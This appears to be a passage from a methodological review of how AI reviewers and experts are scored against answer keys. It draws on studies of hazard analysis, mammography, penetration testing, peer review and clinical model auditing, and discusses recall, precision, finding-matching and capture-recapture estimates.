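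If one expert's list is the answer key, other reviewers score well by finding what she found. In the earlier example of a machine with 20 hazards, the engineer found 15 and the AI found 14, with 11 in common. If a colleague with the same training also finds 14, all on the engineer's list, the colleague and the AI each have a true recall of 70%. Scored against the engineer's list, however, the colleague's recall is 93% and the AI's is 73%, and the three real hazards that only the AI found count as false alarms.

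A key like this can also make harmful checking look helpful. On the second machine, the engineer added one real hazard to the AI's list and deleted three, which reduced the total from 17 to 15. Suppose a like-minded colleague had written the key and left out the same three hazards. The key would have 17 entries, with 14 of them on the AI's list and 15 on the corrected list. Recall would seem to rise from 82% to 88%, and the three deletions would look correct.

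An AI finding that isn't in the key may be a real problem that the experts missed. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, tested AI tools on 50 pieces of software, each with a known security flaw that its developers had since fixed. Their own tool, Creed, usually reported several possible flaws in each. Of the 50 findings it reported first, one per piece of software, 23 matched the known flaw. They examined the other 27 by hand and judged that 14 were real flaws missing from the key, 11 of which developers had already fixed. Counting these 14 as correct raises precision from 46% to 74%.

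Checking the AI's extra findings in this way is better than assuming they are all false, but researchers should also check the experts' extra findings. If they check only the AI's, they will correct its precision but leave the experts' precision too low.

### Deciding whether two findings match

Suppose the key has an entry for "the operator's hand can get caught between the belt and the roller", and the AI writes "unguarded moving parts may cause injury". A lenient scorer would call this a match, but a strict one wouldn't. The lenient scorer might also match the AI's vague sentence to four other entries.

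Usability researchers have found that people disagree on such matches. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators test a product and then decide, alone and in teams, which of their problem descriptions were the same. Ten experts independently matched the same descriptions. The individuals, teams and experts produced similar figures for how much the evaluators overlapped, but they disagreed fundamentally about which descriptions belonged together. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers had 52 novices match one set of descriptions by four methods, which again gave different results. Few usability researchers explain how they matched findings. Of the studies compared in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, only one defined when two descriptions meant the same problem.

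A scorer can reduce the problem by requiring more than a general resemblance. Liu and Böhme accepted a match only if the finding gave both the cause of the flaw and the conditions under which it does harm. Scoring the findings under a second rule, chosen in advance, also helps. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI looked for flaws that researchers had planted in 24 medical prediction models, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in 69 of the 72 attempts under the main rule. The count was the same under a looser rule, which the researchers had planned in advance and which accepted some indirect descriptions of a flaw.

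Matching a reviewer's objection to the known error matters even when the reviewer only has to say whether something is wrong. One model Mahmud tested called 74% of the buggy chip designs buggy, but it identified the actual bug in only 41% of them. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six AI models reviewed statistical claims and criticised every valid one. A scorer who gave credit for any objection would have given them full marks on the flawed claims.

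### Weighting by severity

Ordinary recall counts a missed hazard the same whether it could kill someone or scratch a finger. A scorer can instead give each hazard a weight and measure the share of the total weight that a reviewer finds. Suppose that one of the 20 hazards on the first machine is deadly and weighs as much as 20 minor ones, and that the AI finds it but the engineer doesn't. Weighting then raises the AI's recall from 70% to 85% and lowers the engineer's from 75% to 38%, so the choice of weight determines which of them scores higher.

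Experts don't agree well on severity either. When Jacobsen and colleagues asked each of the four evaluators to pick the ten most severe problems, no problem appeared on all four lists. The hospital teams rated most of their possible failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity, whereas staff who reported similar incidents had recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst possible outcome, while the staff had seen the actual one.

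Many safety teams combine their scores by multiplying severity, likelihood and detectability. Shebl and colleagues object that these scores only put failures in order, since a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Multiplying also makes the effect of a one-point increase in severity depend, oddly, on the other two scores. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 and scores of 8, 3 and 8 both give 192, but raising severity by one point takes the first product to 256 and the second only to 216. These products would make poor weights for an answer key.

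Reporting recall separately for each level of severity is usually safer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* with 357 errors that they had AI models plant in research papers, each designed to be subtle, clear or blatant. They caution that the levels are comparable only within one type of error, so a subtle citation mistake may be harder to find than a subtle arithmetic mistake.

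### Adjudicators

Adjudicators have to judge doubtful matches and findings that aren't in the key. They shouldn't know whether a finding came from a person or an AI, since an expert who expects an AI to invent problems may dismiss a real one. Removing names may not be enough, because AI writing is often easy to recognise. Rewriting all the findings in the same short format would probably help.

Two adjudicators who judge the same findings separately can show how reliable their decisions are, but the simple percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose that each of them rejects 90% of findings and accepts 10%, choosing at random. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

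kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agreed on 91% of findings, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, a much weaker result than 91% suggests. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers marking an AI's answers to legal questions reached a high kappa of 0.88, but they had an official answer to compare with each time. Adjudicators who must decide whether a new hazard is realistic have no such answer.

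### AI models as matchers

AI tools can produce far more findings than people have time to match, so researchers often use another AI model to do the matching. Liu and Böhme chose one from a different company than the model that wrote the findings, because models tend to favour text from their own family. To test the matching model, two doctoral students in computer security matched a random sample of 50 findings without seeing each other's decisions or the AI's. The students agreed on all 50, and the AI agreed with them on 48. In the other two cases, the AI rejected a match that both students had accepted.

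That is 96% agreement, but most of the 50 were probably easy rejections. The five tools in the study reported 912 findings, and the matcher accepted a match for 122 known flaws. A random sample of 50 would contain only about seven accepted matches. If this one did, the matcher found about seven of nine true matches, and rejecting everything would still have given the same answer as the students on about 41 of the 50.

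Liu and Böhme went beyond the sample and checked every match that the AI had accepted, finding only one that was wrong. They also checked the 11 known flaws that Creed seemed to have missed and found that it had correctly described two of them. Counting those two would raise Creed's recall from 78% to 82%, so the matcher's strictness had a noticeable but modest effect.

The AI marker in *Beyond Case Law* was strict too. It marked 10.8% of the answers wrong when people had accepted them, and 0.9% right when people had rejected them. A strict matcher does little harm to a comparison if it is equally strict with everyone, but it may not be. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares AI judges that had certain information with judges that didn't. On one dataset, the difference was +0.263 with one matching method and −0.028 with another. The two methods agreed on 94% of decisions about the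 informed judges but 70% of those about the uninformed ones, and no person had read the decisions to see which method was right.

Comparisons between people and AI could have the same problem. Experts often write short notes full of abbreviations, while AI models write out their explanations, so an AI matcher might recognise more of the AI's findings than the experts'. The sample that people check should therefore include plenty of findings from both, as well as plenty of likely matches.

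Using several AI matchers helps less than it might seem to, because AI models often make the same mistakes, as the fake photographs showed. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from three companies, and all three models agreed on 93.5% of their first decisions, but models can agree and still be wrong. A person checked the matching for only one paper.

### Three obstacles in safety work

Siddique argues that safety analysis resists this kind of scoring by its nature, for three reasons.

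The correct severity rating for a hazard depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell, serious in a clinic whose patients can't move easily, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning. An answer key can describe one setting in detail and give severities for that setting only, so a robot that will work in both factories and homes needs two keys. Scorers can then mark separately whether a reviewer found the hazard and whether she judged its severity correctly.

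Nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete, so no answer key can show that an AI has found every hazard. Some failures come to light only through accidents, often years after engineers have settled the design, and companies rarely share their incident records. Researchers can still use an incomplete key to show that a reviewer missed a known hazard or that a checker deleted one. Recall figures cover only the hazards known so far, but researchers can add hazards to the key as they emerge and score everyone again.

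Experts can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Siddique says that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident. A key that required one particular tree would penalise four of them. The key could instead list the hazards that every sound tree has to cover, and record how many experts accept each additional hazard. Scoring experts who had no part in writing the key also helps, because if they find only 60% of its entries, an AI that finds 60% has done as well as they did.

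These obstacles rule out a single number for how good an AI or an engineer is at safety analysis. They matter less when testing whether an expert's checking helps, because the test compares two versions of one list, for one machine in one setting.

### What two readers miss

The breast cancer study by Jung and colleagues shows how much a good key can add. All 454 women in its main group had already had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other, which tissue samples confirmed. The researchers compared the AI's reading of each woman's mammogram with the radiologists' original report:

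| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The AI's recall was 60% (271 of 454 cancers), and the radiologists' was 54% (243 of 454). Both found 205 of the cancers, only the AI found another 66, and only the radiologists found another 38. Merging the two readings would therefore have given a recall of 68% (309 of 454).

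It would also have added false alarms. The AI flagged 28 of 454 similar women whose cancer had not come back, and the radiologists had read 25 of those 28 as clear. False alarms would be a much bigger problem in practice, because half of the women in this comparison had a new cancer, compared with about 3% of the 15,859 patients the researchers drew them from.

The hospital's radiologists had more information than the AI. They routinely compared each mammogram with earlier ones, and they had made their assessments alongside ultrasound scans. The AI had no earlier images or clinical information. It still found more cancers, but Jung and colleagues say that the study wasn't a direct comparison of AI with radiologists. The ultrasound or earlier images may have helped the radiologists detect some of the 38 cancers that only they found, so it isn't clear how many they would have added from the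 mammogram alone.

Without the tissue samples, a method called capture-recapture might give an estimate of how many cancers both readers had missed. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), an early team applied it to 13 reviews of software plans, but nobody knew the true number of defects.

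Here the two catches are the cancers that each reader found. The AI found 205 of the radiologists' 243 cancers, or 84%. If it also found 84% of all cancers, its 271 imply a total of:

271 × 243 / 205 ≈ 321

The two readers found 309 between them, so this estimate leaves only 12 for both to have missed. They had actually missed 145.

The method fails because the same cancers were hard for both the radiologists and the AI. The AI found 84% of the cancers that the radiologists found, but only 31% of the ones they missed (66 of 211). Among the cancers the AI flagged, its median suspicion score was 81 out of 100 for those the radiologists also found and 33 for those they missed. The radiologists' and the AI's misses correlate at 0.54, on the same measure of error correlation used for the dermatologist and the AI. Some of the 145 cancers that both missed may not have been visible on the mammogram.

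*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists the assumptions behind capture-recapture, including that the two sources are independent, that every case is equally likely to appear in each, and that researchers can reliably tell when both contain the same case. The first two don't hold in the cancer study. With lists of hazards or software flaws, the third can easily fail as well, because someone has to judge whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. If someone matching the records too strictly had missed 20 of the 205 shared cancers, the estimate would have risen from 321 to 356, even though the actual number of cancers was the same.

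*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when a case in one source is more likely to be in the other. The errors of people and AI usually overlap to some extent, so an estimate from one expert's list and one AI's list is best treated as a minimum. If an expert and an AI find 18 hazards between them and the estimated total is 19, there is probably at least one more to find, and there could be ten.

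The two lists alone can't show how far off the estimate is. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that neither the lists' independence nor an equal chance of appearing on them can be tested directly. Measuring the error requires other information, which in the cancer study came from ultrasound, other scans and physical examinations. If the key had contained only the 309 cancers that the AI or the radiologists found on the mammograms, the AI's recall would have appeared to be 88% instead of 60%, and the radiologists' 79% instead of 54%.

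## Hazard analyses scored against expert analyses

Before a new machine, plant or medical device goes into use, engineers list the ways it could hurt someone. Since early 2023, researchers have been giving this work to AI models, then comparing the output with experts' analyses or asking experts to grade it. Most conclude that AI is useful but that an expert has to check its work. Their experiments show that the models make mistakes, but very few test whether an expert's checking would improve the result.

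### Four methods

The studies use four standard methods:

- System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers that give instructions. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether it could cause harm if it is missing, unneeded, badly timed, or too long or short. A harmful case, such as a car's computer braking too late, is an *unsafe control action*.
- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the drawing of a process plant and considers deviations, such as no flow in a pipe or too much pressure in a tank. For each one, they write down causes, consequences and safeguards.
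- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists how each part or step could fail. The two hospital teams that overlooked missed doses were using it.
- Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment under a standard called ISO 26262. Engineers describe a malfunction in a driving situation, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well people could avoid the harm. A table converts the ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

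### Early tests with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber ran one of the first tests in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), using the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They described water heaters of differing complexity and asked 78 questions, such as whether switching the heater on too early could bring the water above 90°C. They marked every word of the answers themselves. Of the 78 answers, 50 (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something wrong. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. One error was the claim that the valve letting water into the tank doesn't affect the temperature of the water coming out, when cold water flowing in would cool the tank.

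Each question already named a possible unsafe control action, so the experiment tested whether ChatGPT's answers were valid, not how many hazards it would have found by itself. Diemert and Weber also noticed that checking ChatGPT's reasons often gave them further ideas, a benefit the scoring left out.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's lists with experts' lists. Their answer keys were published STPA analyses of a car's automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. They worked with ChatGPT in three ways:

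- They made a single request for the whole analysis.
- They made a request for each step, with nobody analysing the answers in between.
- They made a request for each step, and experts analysed each answer before writing the next request.

Given a single request, ChatGPT found some unsafe control actions that the experts hadn't listed but missed some that they had. Both step-by-step methods found everything on the experts' lists and more, and the one that involved experts between steps found the most.

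Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is inadequate without human experts. But ChatGPT reached full recall without anyone correcting its answers, so on these two answer keys an expert could only add hazards that both ChatGPT and the original analysts had missed. The experts did add some, but Qi and colleagues used diagrams to compare the lists and don't report each list's precision.

The answer keys were also fairly easy to match. For the command to brake, the published analysis listed four unsafe control actions: not braking, braking when there is no threat of collision, braking too late, and braking for too long or too briefly. These are close to the questions every analyst is supposed to ask in STPA. ChatGPT's training data may also have included the published analyses.

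Prompt wording also affected the results. Across 38 instructions in the electricity system, a prompt built around STPA's definitions raised the share of correct answers by nine percentage points over a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per instruction than a general-purpose prompt.

Later models did not immediately do better. In a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that GPT-4 wrote. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the STPAs that ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out alone.

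Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, point out that the 2024 study showed GPT-4 only one instruction at a time. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's whole braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios that could lead to harm. Annotators familiar with STPA marked 78% of the actions and 98% of the scenarios as correct and useful, which again measures validity but not recall.

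The 98% figure is too high. The prompt included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios described such hazards. In one of them, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful in an analysis of aircraft brakes. Without them, 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) would count as correct and useful. If experts reviewed real hazard lists this leniently, their checking would remove very little.

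### Plants and consumer products

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same plant drawing to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of each model's scenarios were valid.

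Both results can be true because text can resemble a correct analysis and still be wrong. Suppose the experts wrote "the pump stops, so the reactor overheats" and a model wrote "the pump stops, so the reactor cools". Most of the words match, but an engineer who relied on the model would prepare for the wrong accident. The models' suggested safeguards also varied little, and most were procedures for people to follow. Lee and colleagues see the models as assistants for experts, but tested them only without human help.

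When few scenarios are valid, checking them takes a lot of work. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes an AI workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. If only 19% to 37% were valid, an expert would have to find and remove about 126 to 162 invalid ones. The true share may be much higher, but Liang and Sin had few industrial HAZOPs to score against and relied on experts' opinions instead.

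Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, also relied on expert opinion. They used multi-step prompts and worked examples to have an AI analyse a transportable water production system, then asked experts on the system to judge the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of the output. As with a pooled key, a hazard that both the experts and the AI missed wouldn't count against the AI.

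In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams (2025) asked ChatGPT to list failure modes for six consumer products, fill in FMEA tables and suggest ways to reduce the risks. Product-safety experts then assessed the results, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Can AI Analyze Risks Better than Professional Risk Analysts?*. Some of the output was outlandish or lacked a specialist's depth, and other models had similar strengths and weaknesses. Collier and colleagues suggest that AI could help generate ideas while experts concentrate on reviewing them, but their study didn't test this kind of AI-first review.

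### A benchmark from the car industry

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, built a much larger test from 3,000 cases in real car projects. All involve the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified safety engineers had written the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements.

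Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 of the cases to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt stated the malfunction and the driving situation. Each model had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the safety level.

The models usually identified the people at risk, but they were poor at the ratings. GPT-5.5 chose the right safety level in 42% of cases, and the best model did so in 53%. A model can do fairly well on this measure by always choosing the most common level, so Wu and colleagues also used a score that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. The best model reached only 0.26 out of 1 on that score.

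Some of the hazard descriptions scored badly, as did the ratings. No model scored above 0.20 out of 1 on whether the hazardous event had the right chain of causes and fitted the situation. The paper nevertheless describes the results as a gap between plausible hazard descriptions and unreliable ratings.

Wu and colleagues found two recurring failures. The first is that models omit details of the situation that affect the risk, such as a bend, a slippery road or poor visibility. In one case, the experts described a car accelerating on a downhill road and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model wrote only that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. However, the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it gives the distance but doesn't mention a hill, so the model may not have been given that detail.

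In the second, models misjudge how well people could avoid the accident. In one case, a car is already slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated this easy to control and assigned level B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated the situation very hard to control, which raised the level to D.

That mistake was on the cautious side, but many others understated the risk. The models rated 15% of the cases that needed level A, B or C as QM, where no special safety level applies. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41%. For cases that needed level C, the most serious in the dataset, it rose from 11% to 39%.

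A few simple rules did better than many of the models. One rule treats a situation as fairly hard to control if there is no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and easy to control otherwise. It beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, although its own score was also poor.

Wu and colleagues conclude that experts should focus their oversight on these two failures, but their study doesn't show how well an expert would correct them. The two reviewing engineers agreed about 90% of the time, but they were reviewing existing ratings, which is easier than producing them. An engineer rating the same cases from scratch might match the key much less often. SAFARI also supplies the malfunction in every case, so it doesn't measure how many hazards a model would find in a new car.

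### Which hazards AI misses, and why

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler et al., 2026) reviews 90 papers on AI in safety engineering. Common problems included missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak safeguards. Hazards are especially easy to miss when they depend on a combination of the device, its user and the setting. With an infusion pump, for example, a nurse working under time pressure may enter the wrong dose, or a misleading alarm may delay the response to a blocked tube.

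Researchers offer several explanations for the omissions, and most of them suggest remedies other than an expert's checking:

- The relevant knowledge is in company documents, test reports and complaints that the model has never seen. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore propose a system that retrieves these documents for the AI, though they would still have experts approve every entry.
- The description of the system is incomplete. Diemert and Weber note that a human analyst fills such gaps with reasonable assumptions, which an AI may not make. A fuller description would help.
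- Models tend to write the most likely text, which isn't the same as a complete list, and they may stop before a long list is finished. Several requests could find more than one.

An expert may still be needed after all of these remedies, particularly for hazards that nobody has written down. But the AI's failure to find a hazard when given a single short prompt is weak evidence that only a person could have found it.

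### Risks that the experts missed

Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Words*, found that AI can also find risks missing from an expert analysis. They studied IT security at an Italian company, using scenarios such as a login system released without testing. The answer key came from risk analyses that the company's experts had completed and its clients had accepted. Two people and five versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 analysed the same scenarios. Three reviewers could add a newly reported risk to the key if they judged it to be real.

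The two people never found a risk missing from the answer key. A version of GPT-3.5 that could look up security rules found missing risks in 67% of scenarios, and a similar version of GPT-4 did so in 37%. The two people had only three and five years of experience, compared with 15 to 45 years for the reviewers, but the original analysts had missed these risks too.

The GPT-3.5 version that added the most risks had 100% recall but only 47% precision. Its accuracy was the same as its precision, which, at full recall, means that it never correctly identified anything as safe. Its full recall was therefore at least partly the result of flagging everything as a risk.

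A different version of GPT-3.5, with extra training on the company's past analyses, came much closer to the people:

| | Recall | Precision | Misses per 100 real risks | False alarms per 100 real risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 89% | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 with extra training | 98% | 83% | 2 | 21 |

At these rates, the AI alone does better whenever a false alarm is less than about 95% as harmful as a miss, which is usually the case in security. This version added no new risks to the answer key, perhaps because it had learned to reproduce what past analysts wrote.

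Esposito and colleagues report that human experts were significantly more accurate than AI, but that test compared the experts with the average of all five AI versions. The best version was right 83% of the time, and the experts were right 86% of the time. They recommend AI as a companion for experts but didn't test an expert working with it.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also found a gap in an expert reference. They asked GPT-4o which hazards could lead to which losses in examples from the *STPA Handbook*. The model linked unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury of a non-patient, a reasonable connection that the handbook omits.

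### Asking more than once

In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) tested whether models find more system components when asked repeatedly. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list components such as sensors and actuators (parts that move or switch something) from 100 patents describing technical systems. An STPA analysis requires a list of these components before it can identify unsafe control actions.

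| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 66% | 57% |
| Four requests, merged | 92% | 17% |
| Four requests, merged and checked by AI | 81% | 74% |

If the requests had missed components independently, four requests together would have found about 99% of the components. Some components were evidently hard to find however the request was worded.

For a system with ten components, the merged list would have about nine real entries and 45 false or duplicate ones. Chen and Fleming had the models vote several times on whether each entry was valid, which would leave about eight real entries and three false or duplicate ones. This AI check also removed some real components, just as the engineer on the second machine deleted real hazards.

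A program then combined the components with each type of unsafe action, which raised the average number of cases from 4 to 111 per document. Chen and Fleming didn't score these cases against an expert's list. If the method misses a component, every combination that includes it is also missing, so if it finds 81% of sensors and 81% of actuators, it covers only about 66% of the pairs.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar program that creates a blank entry for every instruction and every type of unsafe action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. It can't skip the question of whether a brake command might come too late, but it still writes the list of controllers and instructions itself and could omit something from it.

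### What the experiments leave open

| Study | AI tested | Who supplied or judged the answers | What it measured | Expert with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber | ChatGPT | the researchers | validity | no |
| Qi and colleagues | ChatGPT | authors of published analyses | recall | yes, without precision |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | annotators who knew STPA | validity | no |
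| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o and three others | experts | similarity and validity | no |
| Collier and colleagues | ChatGPT and others | product-safety experts | quality of output | no |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and eight others | certified engineers | descriptions and ratings | no |
| Esposito and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | company experts and three reviewers | recall and precision | no |
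| Chen and Fleming | GPT-4o and three others | the researchers' dataset | recall and precision for components | no |

Only Qi and colleagues and Esposito and colleagues measured recall against experts' lists of hazards or risks. In both studies, at least one version of AI alone found 98% or more of the listed items. An expert could therefore have added very little to recall, though she might have found problems missing from the lists.

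The other studies mostly show that AI output contains mistakes for a checker to remove. An expert might remove them well, but none of these studies measured how many valid hazards she would also delete. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

In *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), an expert oversaw ChatGPT's risk analyses of industrial machinery, and the final results agreed completely with the correct answers. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from its questioner. An expert who already knows the answer might similarly guide an AI to it, so a perfect joint result doesn't show how much the expert or the AI contributed.

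SAFARI could support a more direct test. Engineers who hadn't seen the reference answers could correct the models' answers to the 1,000 test cases, and researchers could score the answers before and after correction. To test whole hazard lists, researchers would need new cases that no model has seen in training, which Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend.

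## Software security, research papers and data analysis scored for known flaws

Experts have to judge whether a listed hazard is real, but in some other fields researchers can check findings more directly. A security tester can show a weakness is real by exploiting it, and a statistician can compare an estimate with the true answer in simulated data. Five studies from 2026 scored AI against checks like these or against the text of research papers, and four of them also scored experts.

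### One AI against one expert

In a penetration test, an organisation lets security testers attack its computer network and report the weaknesses they find. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 testers eight hours each on identical copies of one network. They paired the testers by experience, then randomly chose one from each pair to work with an AI model. The same AI attacked the network once by itself. Experts checked each reported weakness against the record of the attack and gave valid ones 1 to 8 points for severity.

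| | Average valid findings | Average score | Best score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 testers without AI | 5.6 | 27 | 158 | 3 of 20 |
| 20 testers with AI | 15.3 | 66 | 135 | 13 of 20 |
| AI alone, one run | 22 | 76 | 76 | no |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI found more weaknesses and scored higher than the tester without it. But the average tester with AI found fewer weaknesses and scored lower than the AI alone. On both measures, the results resemble those for the second invented machine.

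In the last column, by contrast, testers with AI did better than the AI alone. Outsiders can't reach the internal network directly, so a tester has to break into the outer part first and work inwards. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI got inside and the AI alone didn't, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that getting deeper is difficult without a person. But one run of the AI is too few to tell, because an AI with the same chance of success as those testers would still fail about one time in three. The AI's 22 findings could equally have been luck.

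AI also has a large lead over individual experts in peer review, where researchers criticise each other's papers before publication. *PRISM* compares five AI review systems with the human reviews of 600 papers submitted to three machine-learning conferences. An AI judge builds its pooled answer key in three steps:

- The judge picks out every criticism in every review of a paper and merges those that describe the same problem.
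- The judge checks each criticism against the paper. One reviewer is enough for a flaw to count, and the judge doesn't know how many reviewers raised it.
- The judge labels each valid flaw as critical, such as a faulty proof, or minor, such as a typing error.

Some criticisms are invalid because the reviewer made something up, misread the paper or asked for something unreasonable. The researchers leave these out of the answer key, give no credit for them and count them separately as false alarms.

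The best AI system, Reviewer2, found 64% of a paper's critical flaws on average, against 31% for individual human reviews. DeepReview found 35%, and the other three systems found 20% to 25%, fewer than the human reviews. With a single plain prompt and no specialised system, the AI model from the security study found 69% of the critical flaws in a subset of 60 papers, against 37% for the human reviews.

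The AI judge may have scored the AI reviewers somewhat too high, because it rarely rejected generic criticisms. Twenty experienced researchers relabelled the criticisms for 30 of the papers. With their labels, recall shifted in favour of the human reviews, but Reviewer2 remained the best of the AI systems.

### What only the experts found

Across all the penetration tests, Yu and colleagues counted 128 different weaknesses. The testers with AI found 104 of them and the testers without AI found 62. Both groups found 46, so the testers with AI found 58 that the others missed and missed 16 that the others found. The remaining eight came only from the AI's solo run. Of the 16 that the testers with AI missed, one was Critical, the highest of five severity levels, and ten were High, the next level down.

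So 20 testers with AI still missed 16 serious weaknesses that people without AI found. Using AI may not explain all 16 misses, because two groups with the same tools would also find somewhat different things in an open-ended test like this. A few skilled people probably found most of the 16, since at least half of the testers without AI had two findings or fewer. An organisation that hired one tester without AI at random would probably have got few of these extra findings.

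The routes that testers took are better evidence that the AI narrowed the search. Of the 13 testers with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same entry point. Two of the three testers without AI who got that far used another route, which didn't work for anyone with AI. Only one tester told the AI to try that route, and when the attempt failed, the AI went back to the usual one.

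AI models also resembled one another when they assessed cancer research. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) covers 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists and four AI models from 2025 assessed each paper. The models tended to name the same limitations in a paper, while the specialists named different ones that didn't conflict. A second specialist would therefore have added more to the first one's list than a second model would have to the first model's. GPT-5 scored how much the answers overlapped, and similar wording may have made the models look more alike than they were.

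In the same study, a trainee clinician-scientist found 13 places where the papers contradicted themselves. GPT-5, when given the full papers, found only one of these, but it also found five that the trainee had missed. Merging their lists would give 18 contradictions, along with two false alarms from GPT-5. This is the clearest case in the five studies of a person finding many real problems that an AI missed.

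When the researchers showed GPT-5 only the relevant passages, it identified 12 of the 13 contradictions. They attributed its earlier failure to the difficulty of handling a long text. That may be right, but by choosing the passages, the researchers had already completed much of the task of finding the contradictions. A program could give the model every pair of passages in a paper, with no person involved, but the model would then have many more chances to raise false alarms.

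### False alarms and other costs

An AI can find nearly every serious flaw and still leave a lot of work for whoever reads its report, as in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, the study that planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models. The researchers trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that older age, for example, might appear to protect patients. In the third, the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a certain blood pressure.

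The AI, GPT-6 Astra, could examine the models only by inventing patients and seeing what each model predicted for them. Its three attempts at each model always had the same outcome, so its 69 successes in 72 attempts are equivalent to 23 in 24 independent tests. That is consistent with a true success rate from 80% to 99%. The AI missed the weakest of the reversed risk factors all three times, so asking again didn't help.

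An ordinary computer program found all 24. The comparison favours the program, because the researchers wrote it to look for three known kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. The AI's prompt also named the three kinds, but the AI had to work out how to search and which risk factors to expect. No doctor or statistician examined the models for flaws, so we can't know from this study whether an expert would have found more than the AI. The program's success does show that people can sometimes put their expertise into a program instead of checking each case themselves.

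The AI also reported many other problems, about 10 for each flawed model and 17 for each clean one. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to pass. The program found no sign of the reported problem in 164 cases (15% of those it checked).

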